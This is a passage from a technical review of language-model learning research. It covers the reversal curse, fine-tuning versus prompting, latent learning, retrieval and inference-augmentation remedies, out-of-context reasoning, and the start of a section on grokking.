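| 48,400 | 2 | 0.88 | 82% |
| 90,000 | 10 | 0.99995 | 80% |

Early in training, simplicity matters most and the model generalises. Later, the lower loss of the memorising predictor outweighs its complexity, and the model quickly loses some of its ability to handle new tasks.

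Training on more tasks delays memorisation. If additional urns raise ΔK to 40 and reduce the loss advantage ΔL to 0.05, the two predictors are level at (40/0.05)² = 640,000 steps instead of 40,000. The loss advantage shrinks because a large enough collection of urns resembles the whole range. A training run of fixed length may then end before the model memorises, which would look like a threshold in the number of tasks.

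Wurgaft and colleagues tested the account on urns, linear regression and a classification task. They adjusted only three constants, α, β and γ, for each setting, and predicted the transformers' outputs very closely. In regression, the account explained 97% of the variance on average. It also explains a result that Raventós and colleagues had called non-Bayesian. A transformer that generalises is not using the best strategy for its training data, but its behaviour is close to Bayesian if we include a preference for simplicity.

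The account has been shown to work only for small transformers whose behaviour two known predictors can describe, and only on sequences from the training tasks. Nobody can list all the tasks in a large part of the web. The distinction between memorising and generalising also differs from the one between exemplars and rules, because a predictor that handles new tasks could do so by comparing examples or by looking for a rule.

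Still, the same reasoning might apply to rules and exemplars. A more complex procedure for finding rules could reduce the loss on text with many sparse rules, but not in few-shot training, where comparing whole stimuli already solved every sequence. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks penalise complexity less, so larger models should adopt such a procedure sooner, which matches the trend Chan and colleagues observed. The same property would lead larger models to memorise more when memorising is the complex option, as they did with the invented taxonomy. To test this extension, researchers would have to vary both model size and the amount of rule-like structure in the pretraining data, then give every model the same partial exposure test.

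## Facts learned by fine-tuning compared with facts read in the prompt

When a pretrained model gets the same new facts once by fine-tuning and once in the prompt, the results differ most on reversal questions, which ask for a fact in the opposite direction from how it was stated. For example, a model given "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" is asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*.

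### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that fine-tuned language models fail at reversal almost completely. They invented celebrities, each with a unique description, so that the models could not already know the answers. In one set of 30 facts the name came first, and in another the description came first. A third set stated each fact in both orders, in separate documents, to show the models that such facts are reversible. With 30 paraphrases of every fact in each order, this made 3,600 short documents. The researchers then asked about the first two sets in new wordings. The largest GPT-3 model gave these results:

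| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps the order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to the scoring, since it is harder to reproduce a whole description exactly than a name.

A model that has partly learned a fact may still answer wrongly, so the researchers also looked at probabilities. When given a description, the models assigned no higher probability to the correct name than to a random name. This held in all 12 training runs, three at each of four model sizes. Training on a dataset of 40,000 documents did not help the smallest model either.

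GPT-3 could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, with 100% accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of model size and direction and 97% in the other. But this was a much easier test, because the model had a single statement to consult and was given three worked demonstrations.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given a parent it had already named, it named the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Llama-1 models, which were not used to choose the pairs, were also much better at naming parents than children.

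*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is not always a valid inverse of "A is B". For example, "Anna is a doctor" does not tell us that a particular doctor is Anna. The usual summary of the curse, that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", is therefore a little loose. A fair test needs a description that fits only one person, or a relation with a definite inverse.

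### Why learning B after A need not teach A after B

For the statement "A is B", the next-token loss is

loss = −log P(A) − log P(is | A) − log P(B | A is)

When a model is trained on "A is B", it predicts A before it has read B, so no term in the training loss rewards predicting A from B. A language model does not connect the two directions by applying Bayes' rule to its own predictions, P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B). It computes each probability separately from its weights, and "B is A" is a different string from "A is B".

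Suppose a very simple model uses a separate weight as the score for each pair of input and output, and chooses between two films for each director and two directors for each film. Every answer starts with a probability of 50%. Training on "Daphne Barrington, *A Journey Through Time*" could raise the probability of the film given the director to 99%. The probability of the director given the film would stay at 50%, because it depends on different weights, which have zero gradient.

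A transformer shares weights between inputs, so an update from training it to predict B from A could in principle also affect how it predicts A from B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may add information about B to the representation of A, but that it is "myopic" because it depends on predicting B from A now, not on predicting A from B later. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for a simplified one-layer transformer in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. After training in one direction, the correct answer to the reverse question scores exactly the same as the other candidates.

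When the statement is in the prompt, attention can match the description in the question to the one in the statement and retrieve the name, whether the statement gives the name or the description first.

The failure could also occur because models do not understand inverse relations such as father and son. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested this by training small models from scratch on invented families. If a model has read "A is the father of B", the question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation but still goes from A to B, while "Who is the father of B?" keeps the relation but goes from B to A. With suitable training data, the models got over 95% right on inverse relations in the original order, but did far worse when the order changed. Symmetric relations such as "friend" showed the same gap. The gap almost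 vanished for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders. Word order was therefore the main obstacle in these models.

The gap also appeared when Zhu and colleagues put the statement in the prompt, so a transformer cannot automatically reverse what it reads. GPT-3 presumably learned to reverse statements in its prompt from pretraining on ordinary text, where writers often restate a fact in another order.

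### The same facts by both routes

Lampinen and colleagues made the comparison more even. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on several datasets, usually for 200 to 1,000 updates, and also tested it with the training documents together in the prompt. In all but one test, the model's answer was the candidate it gave the highest probability. The prompt did not list the candidates, so the model could not compare them side by side.

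| Dataset | Training material | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities | 3,600 documents | Name from description, 4 candidates | Prompt near 100%, fine-tuning near 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 100 comparisons, each in 10 examples | Reversed comparison, 2 candidates | Prompt better, by a smaller margin |
| Syllogisms | 69 examples | Relation between two terms, 6 candidates | Prompt much better, fine-tuning above chance |
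| Semantic hierarchy | 2,200 documents on 110 categories | Rephrasings, reversals, deductions, held-out categories | Prompt moderately better overall, hardly at all on held-out categories |
| Derivatoids | Small sets of worked examples | New expressions, scored by overlap | Prompt generally better with few examples |

The celebrities came from the original reversal experiment. Guessing would give 25%, so a score near zero means the fine-tuned model systematically favoured wrong answers. It always preferred names it had learned to produce at the end of a training sentence, whatever the description. The low score therefore reflects this preference as well as a missing association. The earlier comparison of probabilities is better evidence that the association was missing.

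The nonsense dataset contained statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". The prompt's advantage may have been smaller here because the words were invented. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model's accuracy with the facts in the prompt fell significantly. They suspect that a model uses a long prompt less well when it has no expectations about the words in it.

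Each syllogism gave two premises, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model had to choose among six statements about troff and yomp, which used "all", "some" or "no" in either direction. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The fine-tuned model may have beaten that rate by associating words that occur together. After training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", for example, a model might assign a high probability to "All X include Z" without making the inference. That shortcut fails for most kinds of syllogism, such as those where "some" replaces "all". The model did much better when the premises were in its prompt.

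The semantic hierarchy had the structure of real knowledge, but with nonsense words in place of the nouns, verbs and adjectives. With real words put back, the documents might state that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, and a test question might be whether dogs are warm-blooded. Each category had up to six properties of its own and inherited others from the categories above it. The wrong answers were properties or entities that belonged to a different category, so familiar word pairings did not reveal the right answer.

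Here fine-tuning produced some reversals, at a rate above chance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts gave the model another way to reach the reversed statement. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may more easily conclude that eagles are birds if it has also learned that eagles have wings. This could be association rather than logic, but it shows that models can sometimes overcome the reversal curse when a fact is connected to others they have learned. Models still did clearly better on reversals and syllogisms when the facts were in the prompt, and better by a smaller margin on rephrased facts.

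The model did poorly on the held-out categories whether it learned the facts by fine-tuning or read them in the prompt. The training documents gave only one fact about each of these categories, its parent category, and the test covered everything that followed from it. Putting the facts in the prompt barely helped, so access to them was not enough for the model to draw these inferences reliably.

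The hierarchy comparison was also somewhat uneven. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, which would be about 275 here, because longer prompts caused interference. Some facts appeared in several documents, but others may have been missing from the prompt. Missing facts would have lowered the accuracy of prompting, while the shorter length would have raised it, so it is unclear whether the sampling favoured prompting or fine-tuning.

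Derivatoids test a procedure rather than facts. They are an invented counterpart of derivatives in calculus, with rules such as

- bˣ becomes x^b
- sin(x) becomes meep(x)
- a product u × v becomes v × u + (derivatoid of u) × (derivatoid of v)

so 35ˣ × sin(x) becomes sin(x) × 35ˣ + x³⁵ × meep(x). The model saw some combinations of functions in its examples and had to transform others. Results from the prompt changed little as the number of examples grew, while fine-tuning improved steadily from a lower start.

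This is the weakest of the five comparisons, and Lampinen and colleagues call it preliminary. The score, ROUGE-L, measures the longest sequence of pieces that the output shares with the correct answer. Since the correct answer contains the original factors in swapped order, a model could get partial credit by copying them. Scores on new combinations were also about the same as on familiar ones, so we can learn little from the test about how the model generalises to new ones.

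All these results come from one model family. On some parts of the hierarchy, including syllogisms, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse when it read the facts in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. The prompt's advantage therefore depends on how well a model uses its context. It also depends on the fine-tuning data, because both models generalised better after training on inferences that a model had drawn in context.

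### Facts tied to the wording of the training text

Fine-tuned facts can be hard to retrieve even when the prompt keeps the order used in training. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained a 410-million-parameter model on invented capitals, always stated in the form "The capital of X is Y". The model completed that sentence correctly for nearly every country they tested. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", as in a list, it gave the right answer 0% of the time, and training four times as long made no difference.

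A second copy of the model was first trained on 1,000 other capitals in five wordings, then received the same training on the new ones. It answered the list prompt correctly 97.7% of the time, although neither stage had used that wording. It had learned how to respond to such requests before it learned the new facts. Accuracy was still 64% when the capitals in the first stage were wrong.

To find out what had changed, Jang and colleagues looked at the model's internal activity just before the answer. In the model without practice, they replaced the activity from the list prompt with the activity from "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0% to 96%. The facts were already in the weights, but the wording of the list prompt did not activate them.

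Practice of this kind does not remove the reversal curse. The third set of celebrity facts gave models practice with thirty facts in both orders, and they still could not reverse the others. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports the same failure with much more practice. Its models trained on 39,800 sequences that covered nearly all the facts in both directions. After ordinary next-token training, their accuracy was still near zero on the reverse of 200 facts that had appeared in one direction only. These results probably differ from Jang and colleagues' because all of Jang and colleagues' wordings went from country to capital, so practice only had to make an existing association easier to use, whereas reversal needs an association that training has not formed.

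### Do cures for reversal create one reusable fact?

The simplest fix is to train on text in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on the same text with its word order reversed, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Another approach is to change the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) concludes that all the proposed methods expose models to both directions.

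A model that passes a reversal test might have learned one fact that it can use either way, or it might have learned two separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared two objectives to find out. In masked language modelling, the model sees the words on both sides of a gap and predicts what is missing. In masked fine-tuning, a left-to-right model reads a copy of a sentence with some words hidden, then predicts the full sentence. The table shows accuracy on reversed facts, first with each objective as usual, then when training never hid the item that the reverse question asks for:

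| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Answer never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The two objectives are not directly comparable on the last two datasets, because the masked language model had 340 million parameters and the left-to-right model had 4 billion. In the last column, which is more informative, reversal worked only if training had also required the model to predict the first item, so reading the words on both sides was not enough. The objectives seem to overcome the reversal curse by training the model to predict in the reverse direction.

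Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined the models' internal activity at the point where the answer was due. The activity for a fact and the activity for its reverse remained far apart. They also looked for a consistent shift from facts to their reverses, like the shift from "king" to "queen" in some models of word meaning. In the model with masked fine-tuning, a linear classifier could not distinguish the shift to a reverse from the shift to an unrelated fact. In the masked language model, the classifier mainly confused reverses with other facts about the same entity. The researchers conclude that models trained with either objective store the two directions as separate entries.

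The evidence about storage is suggestive at best, and much weaker than the evidence that each direction needs its own training. The model's activity just before an answer partly reflects what it is about to produce. A fact and its reverse have different answers, so their activity might look far apart even if both came from a single stored fact. The distances were also averages over only 20 facts, and a linear classifier would miss a more complicated connection.

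Access to the words on both sides does not always remove the problem. Diffusion language models can fill in hidden words in any order, and the one that Zhu and colleagues trained showed almost no gap between the two directions. But *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites recent analyses that found reversal failures in models with bidirectional attention.

### The identity bridge

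If a model could answer questions in the reverse direction without being trained on that direction, that would be better evidence that it had learned a reusable fact. Ma and colleagues propose adding "identity bridge" statements to the training data, which connect an entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These statements contain no information about who is married to whom, but they change which solution gradient descent finds.

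In the one-layer model, the weights form a table of scores. For a single couple, it looks like this:

| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Output: Alice | identity | reverse |
| Output: Bob | forward | identity |

Gradient descent in this model favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be low when the rows are multiples of one another. Suppose training requires only that the forward score be 1. The smallest table then has zeros everywhere else, including the reverse score. Now suppose the identity statements require both identity scores to be 1 as well. If the reverse score is x, between 0 and 1, the norm is

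√(4 + (1 − x)²)

This is 2.24 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1, so the smallest table contains the reverse score without any training on it. The example leaves out the relations and the other couples, but Ma and colleagues prove the same effect for many pairs. A preference for small weights also produced rankings from adjacent pairs. For reversal, the same kind of preference can help or hurt, depending on the rest of the training data.

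The proof assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites, so the model already represents them as inverses. To test the idea, the researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 randomly matched couples. Training on sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. With sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and six copies of each forward fact, the model answered about 50% of reverse questions correctly, compared with none after training on forward facts alone. But this wording also trains the model to answer "Alice" to a question about a wife, so it does more than connect Alice to herself.

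The result was fragile in other ways too. When asked who Bob's wife is, the models tended to copy the name from the question and answer "Bob". Accuracy ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. It was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers, but only 10% when they were three tokens long. Still, the experiment shows that models trained left to right can reverse some facts without being trained on the reversed statements.

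### Is reversal a binding problem?

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, offer an explanation of why names matter. The binding problem is how a brain or a neural network combines scattered information into a single object or concept. They first represented each entity by a single vector instead of a name. After seeing facts in both directions for some entities, standard transformers learned to reverse facts about other entities that they had seen in only one direction. Their mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98. A model that always ranked the correct answer first would score 1, and one that always ranked it second would score 0.5.

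When the entities had two-token names, accuracy was 0.0%. The successful models also used left-to-right prediction, so it cannot be the whole cause. This need not contradict what Zhu and colleagues found, since the people in their invented families had three-part names with many shared parts.

Wang and Sun propose two causes. One is that a transformer represents Bob inconsistently, in its early layers when it reads the name and in its late layers when it is about to produce it. So what the model learns about Bob as an answer may not carry over to Bob in a question. This would also help explain why reversal is easier from a prompt, where the model reads Bob in both the statement and the question.

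The other cause is entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs another with a similar name. If a is the representation of one entity, an update changes it by

change in a = −η(‖α‖²g_a + (α·β)g_b)

Here α and β are the activity patterns that the two names produce, and g_a and g_b are the gradients for the two entities. If the patterns do not overlap, α·β is zero and the second entity has no effect. If they are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² is 2 and α·β is 1, so the second entity's gradient counts half as much as the first's.

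To test both ideas, they built a model that predicts the representation of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name. It could reverse facts, but did worse when it had more layers or when more entities shared each part of a name. Adding a memory layer that keeps names separate improved it considerably. These results support both causes, but the researchers had to specify where each entity's representation was, and the memory layer assumed that every entity has exactly one name. Nobody has shown that the same two causes explain the failure in large pretrained models, although the identity bridge's success with one-token names fits this explanation.

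### Reversal in recent models

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer. They then asked about the fact without the passage, in the original direction and in reverse. Without step-by-step thinking, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions about facts it had stored. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

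Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when they were multiple choice. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but cannot always recall it. However, multiple choice lets a model check each option in the direction it learned. If the question is which band first played at the Boardwalk club, the model can start from the option "Oasis" and recall where Oasis first played. It could then pick the right answer without having learned any association from the club to the band.

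Thinking before answering reduced GPT-5's gap from nine percentage points to two. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes such gains to the extra computation and to related facts that the model recalls while thinking. Thinking may also help with reversal, because a fact that the model has written down is then in its context.

The gap is much smaller than in the experiments with invented celebrities, but this does not show that newer models are better at reversing facts. Real facts often appear in both orders in pretraining text, and nobody outside the companies that train the models knows which facts appeared in only one. In the controlled experiments of 2026, models with one to four billion parameters still scored close to zero after ordinary fine-tuning in one direction when tested in the other.

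The newest models with published reversal results seem to be GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, both from late 2025. Nobody appears to have published a reversal test on a model released in 2026, so the size of the gap in current models is unknown.

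## Why fine-tuning leaves implied information unused, and two remedies

The reversal curse may be one case of a wider difference between how neural networks and animals learn. In 1929 the psychologist H. C. Blodgett described what psychologists call latent learning, in which rats seemed to learn things they had no use for at the time. Edward Tolman developed the idea in 1948. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored any food or water they came across. When they later returned hungry or thirsty, they went straight to whichever they needed.

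Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that neural networks mostly lack this ability. They think gradient training stores what was needed for the training task but little of the latent information, meaning whatever else the example implied.

*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) applies the term to a different part of the rat experiments, the fact that the reward came late. It found that language models improved while practising without rewards, and then gained more from rewards than models that had received them throughout. This result is about how well a model learns one task, whereas Lampinen and colleagues ask whether a model can use what it has learned for another task.

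### A question that training never asked

In the formal version of the claim, a training example has an input x, a task cue t and a correct output f(x, t). Let x be the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" and t the question "Who did Plato teach?", so that f(x, t) is "Aristotle". The sentence also answers a different question, t′, "Who taught Aristotle?", but training never asks it about this sentence. The model has, however, learned to answer questions like t′ from other examples. Lampinen and colleagues predict the following:

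| Sentence in the context? | Question | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Who did Plato teach? | Correct |
| No | Who did Plato teach? | Correct, from the weights |
| Yes | Who taught Aristotle? | Correct, from the context |
| No | Who taught Aristotle? | Wrong |

The model can recall the fact without the sentence, and it can answer the reverse question with the sentence. It has everything it needs for the last row, but it is still predicted to fail there.

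As with the reversal curse, no term in the training loss rewards the missing answer, so the update improves the answer to t′ only if that happens to help with something else. The model might learn that people who read this sentence often ask who taught Aristotle, but learning to predict the question wouldn't store the answer.

The claim is compatible with a lot of generalisation from weights. A model that has learned to answer one kind of question about many documents can usually answer it about a new document. The associations it learns also sometimes give the right answer to an untrained question. Lampinen and colleagues accept that networks can generalise to new grammatical and causal structures too. They expect a model to fail when it needs a specific fact from a past example for a task that differs enough from its training.

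The claim's weak point is the phrase "sufficiently different", which the formal sketch does not define. A defender of the claim can explain a success by saying that the tasks were similar after all, or that an association revealed the answer, so the experiments are more informative than the formalism.

### Reversals, codebooks and mazes

Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers from scratch with and without oracle retrieval. During both training and testing, the oracle always placed at least one relevant past example in the context, usually among irrelevant ones. This comparison measures how much a perfect memory search would help, but doesn't show how to build one.

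The reversal test used 20,000 invented facts about 1,000 entities. The training data stated all but 200 of the facts in both directions, and those 200 in only one. The standard model could recall the 200 facts in the trained direction and could reverse facts in its context, but it scored close to zero when it had to reverse the 200 from its weights. With retrieval, it did very well.

In another test, each of 4,096 codebooks mapped 40 symbols to other symbols. The training data included every codebook's full definition and many encoded messages. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a message the model had to encode. The standard model could recite these definitions, and it could encode the missing symbols when the definition was in its context. Without the definition in context, it almost always failed to encode them, while the model with retrieval succeeded.

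The codebook result shows that word order can't be the whole problem, at least in small transformers. The definition lists each symbol before its translation, which is the order that encoding requires, so the test involves no reversal.

The maze test is closest to the original experiments with rats. An agent could see only the five-by-five block of squares around it and had to find a named object. Each maze contained 20 objects, but only 15 were goals in training. The agent often passed the other five but never had to go to them. In one version it learned by imitating the best routes through 100 mazes, and in the other by trial and error in 3,072 larger mazes.

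Agents in both versions were much worse at reaching objects that had never been goals. Retrieval helped significantly, but the agents still did far worse than on familiar goals. The oracle gave the imitating agent a great deal of help, because it retrieved only routes from the same maze that included the object and started at or near the agent's current position. Such a route is close to a set of directions. In the trial-and-error version, retrieval no longer produced strong generalisation when the researchers cut the number of mazes to 100.

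Retrieval helped least on a larger version of the invented hierarchy of categories and properties. When similar entities shared many properties, the standard model could often infer a missing fact by association. Association was less useful when the wrong answers came from the same branch of the hierarchy, and retrieval then had a clearer but still modest advantage.

Two controls suggest that the content of the retrieved examples matters. Training on much larger batches without retrieval did not help with the held-out reversals or codebook symbols, and retrieving irrelevant examples did not help in the reversal test.

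### Why retrieval needs practice

Having the right example in the context helps only if the model has learned to use it. One in eight of the original reversal examples contained both a fact and its reverse, so the model could practise in-context learning within a single example. When Lampinen and colleagues removed these, accuracy on the held-out reversals fell to about 12%, even with the oracle. In the codebook test, removing the examples that contained both a definition and a message cut accuracy on the missing symbols to about 6%. An agent that pursued one goal per episode, instead of five in the same maze, also failed on the objects that had never been goals.

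This is surprising, because the oracle supplied relevant examples throughout training and the models could have learned to use them. The researchers did not isolate the reason, but a model may have little to gain from consulting a retrieved example once its weights contain the training answers. A retrieved fact also lies among irrelevant ones, whereas a fact and its reverse in the same example are adjacent, which makes their connection easier to discover.

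Either way, the result fits the earlier experiments, where small transformers used their context only in ways that training had rewarded. It may also explain the modest benefit on the hierarchy, whose documents gave the model little clear practice of this kind. A pretrained language model has presumably had plenty of such practice from ordinary text.

### Complementary learning systems

Lampinen and colleagues took the idea of retrieval from research on the brain. James McClelland, a co-author, had helped propose the theory of complementary learning systems in 1995. In this theory, the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences, while the neocortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common. If the neocortex learned each new fact quickly, it could disrupt what it had already learned. The hippocampus can instead store the new memory and replay it, so the neocortex learns it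 gradually.

The 2025 paper suggests a further advantage of having two systems. A stored experience keeps details that no task has needed yet, so an animal can use them later for a new purpose. In this analogy, a model's weights correspond to the neocortex and its retrieved examples to memories in the hippocampus.

The animal evidence is mixed. A 1968 study found no latent learning in rats with damage to the hippocampus, but a 1982 study found it in such rats. Lampinen and colleagues therefore suggest only that this kind of memory contributes to some forms of latent learning. An animal also has to find the right memory by itself, whereas the oracle finds it for the model.

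Brains seem to replay experiences both during decisions and at rest. Replay during a decision resembles retrieval, while replay at rest is more like the other remedy, in which implications are worked out in advance.

### Fine-tuning on inferences drawn in context

Lampinen and colleagues proposed this remedy earlier in 2025, in their comparison of fine-tuning and prompting. They found that Gemini 1.5 Flash drew more inferences from facts in its prompt than from facts in its weights, so they augmented the fine-tuning data with inferences that a language model had drawn in context.

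They did this in two ways. In local augmentation, the model receives one sentence at a time, with instructions and worked examples that show how to rephrase and reverse a statement. One example turns "Engineering is simpler than science" into "Science is more complex than engineering". In global augmentation, the model receives the whole training set and one target document, and writes out what follows from that document combined with the others, so it can add conclusions that depend on two documents.

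Fine-tuning on the augmented datasets did about as well as prompting on the fictional celebrities, and better on the nonsense comparisons and the syllogisms. It also did better in many of the hierarchy tests, although the held-out categories remained difficult. Global augmentation generally gave the best results in the hierarchy tests, by a small margin. Augmentation also helped the smaller Flash-8B model.

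Augmentation worked better when the researchers split the documents into single sentences. They suggest that if the previous sentence already makes a rephrased fact easy to predict, the model can rely on that context, and training does less to store the fact in the weights. Without augmentation, splitting sometimes made the results worse.

These results show that a model can use implied information from its weights once training has made that information explicit, but not that it has learned to draw the inferences from its weights. The augmented data probably contained many of the test answers, since the local prompt includes an example that turns "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips", the same kind of reversal that the nonsense comparisons test.

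### What each remedy must know in advance

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested whether the benefit of augmentation carries over to new facts. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two invented hierarchies, with 7,140 documents for each, but augmented the data for only one. The model learned the added inferences but showed no measurable benefit on the unaugmented hierarchy.

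Augmentation thus requires developers to anticipate, before training, what kinds of questions people will ask. Local augmentation targets rephrasings and reversals. Global augmentation is more open-ended, but no model can write out everything that a large collection implies. A thousand facts form 499,500 pairs, most of which imply nothing useful. After training, however, the model can answer from a short prompt without a search.

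Retrieval doesn't require anyone to anticipate the questions, because the system keeps the original documents. But it has to find the relevant one when a question arrives, and results with the oracle don't show how hard this can be, because the oracle skips the search. The search is easy for "Who taught Aristotle?", which shares a name and a verb with the sentence that answers it. It is harder for a question about whether a dessert is safe for someone with a nut allergy, since the answer may depend on a document that mentions marzipan but not nuts.

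Chaudhry and colleagues propose avoiding both requirements by training the model to think before answering, so that it recalls facts from its weights and writes them into its context. A stronger model provided a few examples of useful thinking, and reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers. Unlike augmentation, this training also helped with the hierarchy that it had not used. On some inferences that combine facts, including syllogisms, the model did almost as well as it did with all the documents in the prompt.

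Thinking helped much less with reversals that no chain of other facts could support. When asked which celebrity swam with the Kraken, the model recalled one name after another, along with each person's description, until it found a match. Each check went from name to description, the direction the model had learned, so it never had to reverse a fact. A random search without repeats through the dataset's 120 names would take about 60 guesses on average, and the same approach would be impractical with a million names.

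The checks were also unreliable, and accuracy on a single attempt remained low. Guessing and checking still worked better than ordinary fine-tuning, which failed even when the model had 16 attempts. To make guessing possible, the researchers had separately trained the model to produce the celebrities' names without any description.

### Out-of-context reasoning

Some experiments seem to contradict the claim that weights store little of what an example implies. They test out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information that was in its training documents but is not in the prompt, and does so without writing out intermediate steps.

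In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin AI answers in German". They asked the model to respond as Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin's answers. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the model behaved as described at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, a difference the researchers attribute to noise. After training on 300 paraphrases of each description instead, it did so 17% of the time.

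A harder version required the model to combine two documents. One said that the company Latent had released Pangolin, and another said that Pangolin answers in German. The prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. Across the seven chatbots, the best model behaved correctly 9% of the time. But with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German on most of the test questions.

Lampinen and colleagues reply that success rates in such studies are usually low, and that associations alone may produce the answers. If training links Latent with Pangolin and Pangolin with German, a mention of Latent could make German more likely without any inference. This is a plausible explanation for the German chatbot, but it also shows how easily one can explain a success without giving up the claim.

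*Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) found an even smaller effect of stated facts. Meinke and Evans fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on examples in which it refused all medical questions, and on statements that it should answer questions about particular parts of the body. On average, the statements shifted the log-odds of giving advice by 0.58 in the direction they described, which multiplies the odds by e^0.58, or about 1.8. A probability of 1% would therefore become about 1.8% (the paper gives 3%). The effect was systematic, and keyword matching did not explain it. However, the statements contradicted the examples, so the test measures how a model weighs conflicting evidence as well as what it can infer.

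Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest counter-evidence in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between well-known cities and places code-named, for example, "City 50337". No document identified City 50337 as Paris, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models were right 56% of the time on average. They could also answer questions about the city's country and its food.

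In another task, models learned simple functions from pairs of inputs and outputs. They could then often write down the function, and could find the input for a given output even though training had always put the input first. The researchers suggest that the models avoid the reversal curse here because the functions are simple and the models already know how to invert such functions. By contrast, the link between a celebrity and an invented description is arbitrary.

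Fine-tuning beat prompting on all five of the researchers' tasks, but it used up to 32,000 relevant examples, while the prompts contained at most 200. The researchers also chose the tasks to demonstrate out-of-context reasoning, did not optimise the prompts and did not let the models reason in writing. Going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt made little difference, so the number of examples may not explain the gap. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 when prompted.

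These results can be reconciled with the claim about latent learning. Knowing that City 50337 is Paris helps a model predict about 5,000 training answers, so training rewards it for working this out, whereas being able to name Aristotle's teacher does not help it predict anything in "Plato taught Aristotle". But the claim should be qualified to allow that if a hidden fact makes the training data easier to predict, gradient updates can store it, and the model may then use it to answer questions that did not appear in training.

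Gradient training can also generalise too much. Huang (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argues that fine-tuned models associate concepts whether or not they are related, and that this produces both correct inferences and hallucinations. The theoretical explanation is gradient training's bias towards solutions with a small nuclear norm, as in the proof about identity bridges.

Other studies have found even broader effects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes earlier work in which training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it act as if it were living in that century, even when the topic wasn't birds. So fine-tuning can change a model's manner or attitude across many topics, while the model still fails to use a simple implication of a single fact.

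### Very long training

Some networks begin to generalise only long after they have learned all their training answers, which is called grokking. Wang, Yue and colleagues used grokking to test whether transformers can learn to combine facts stored in their weights, in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). The training data contained 40,000 single facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and many combined facts, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964".

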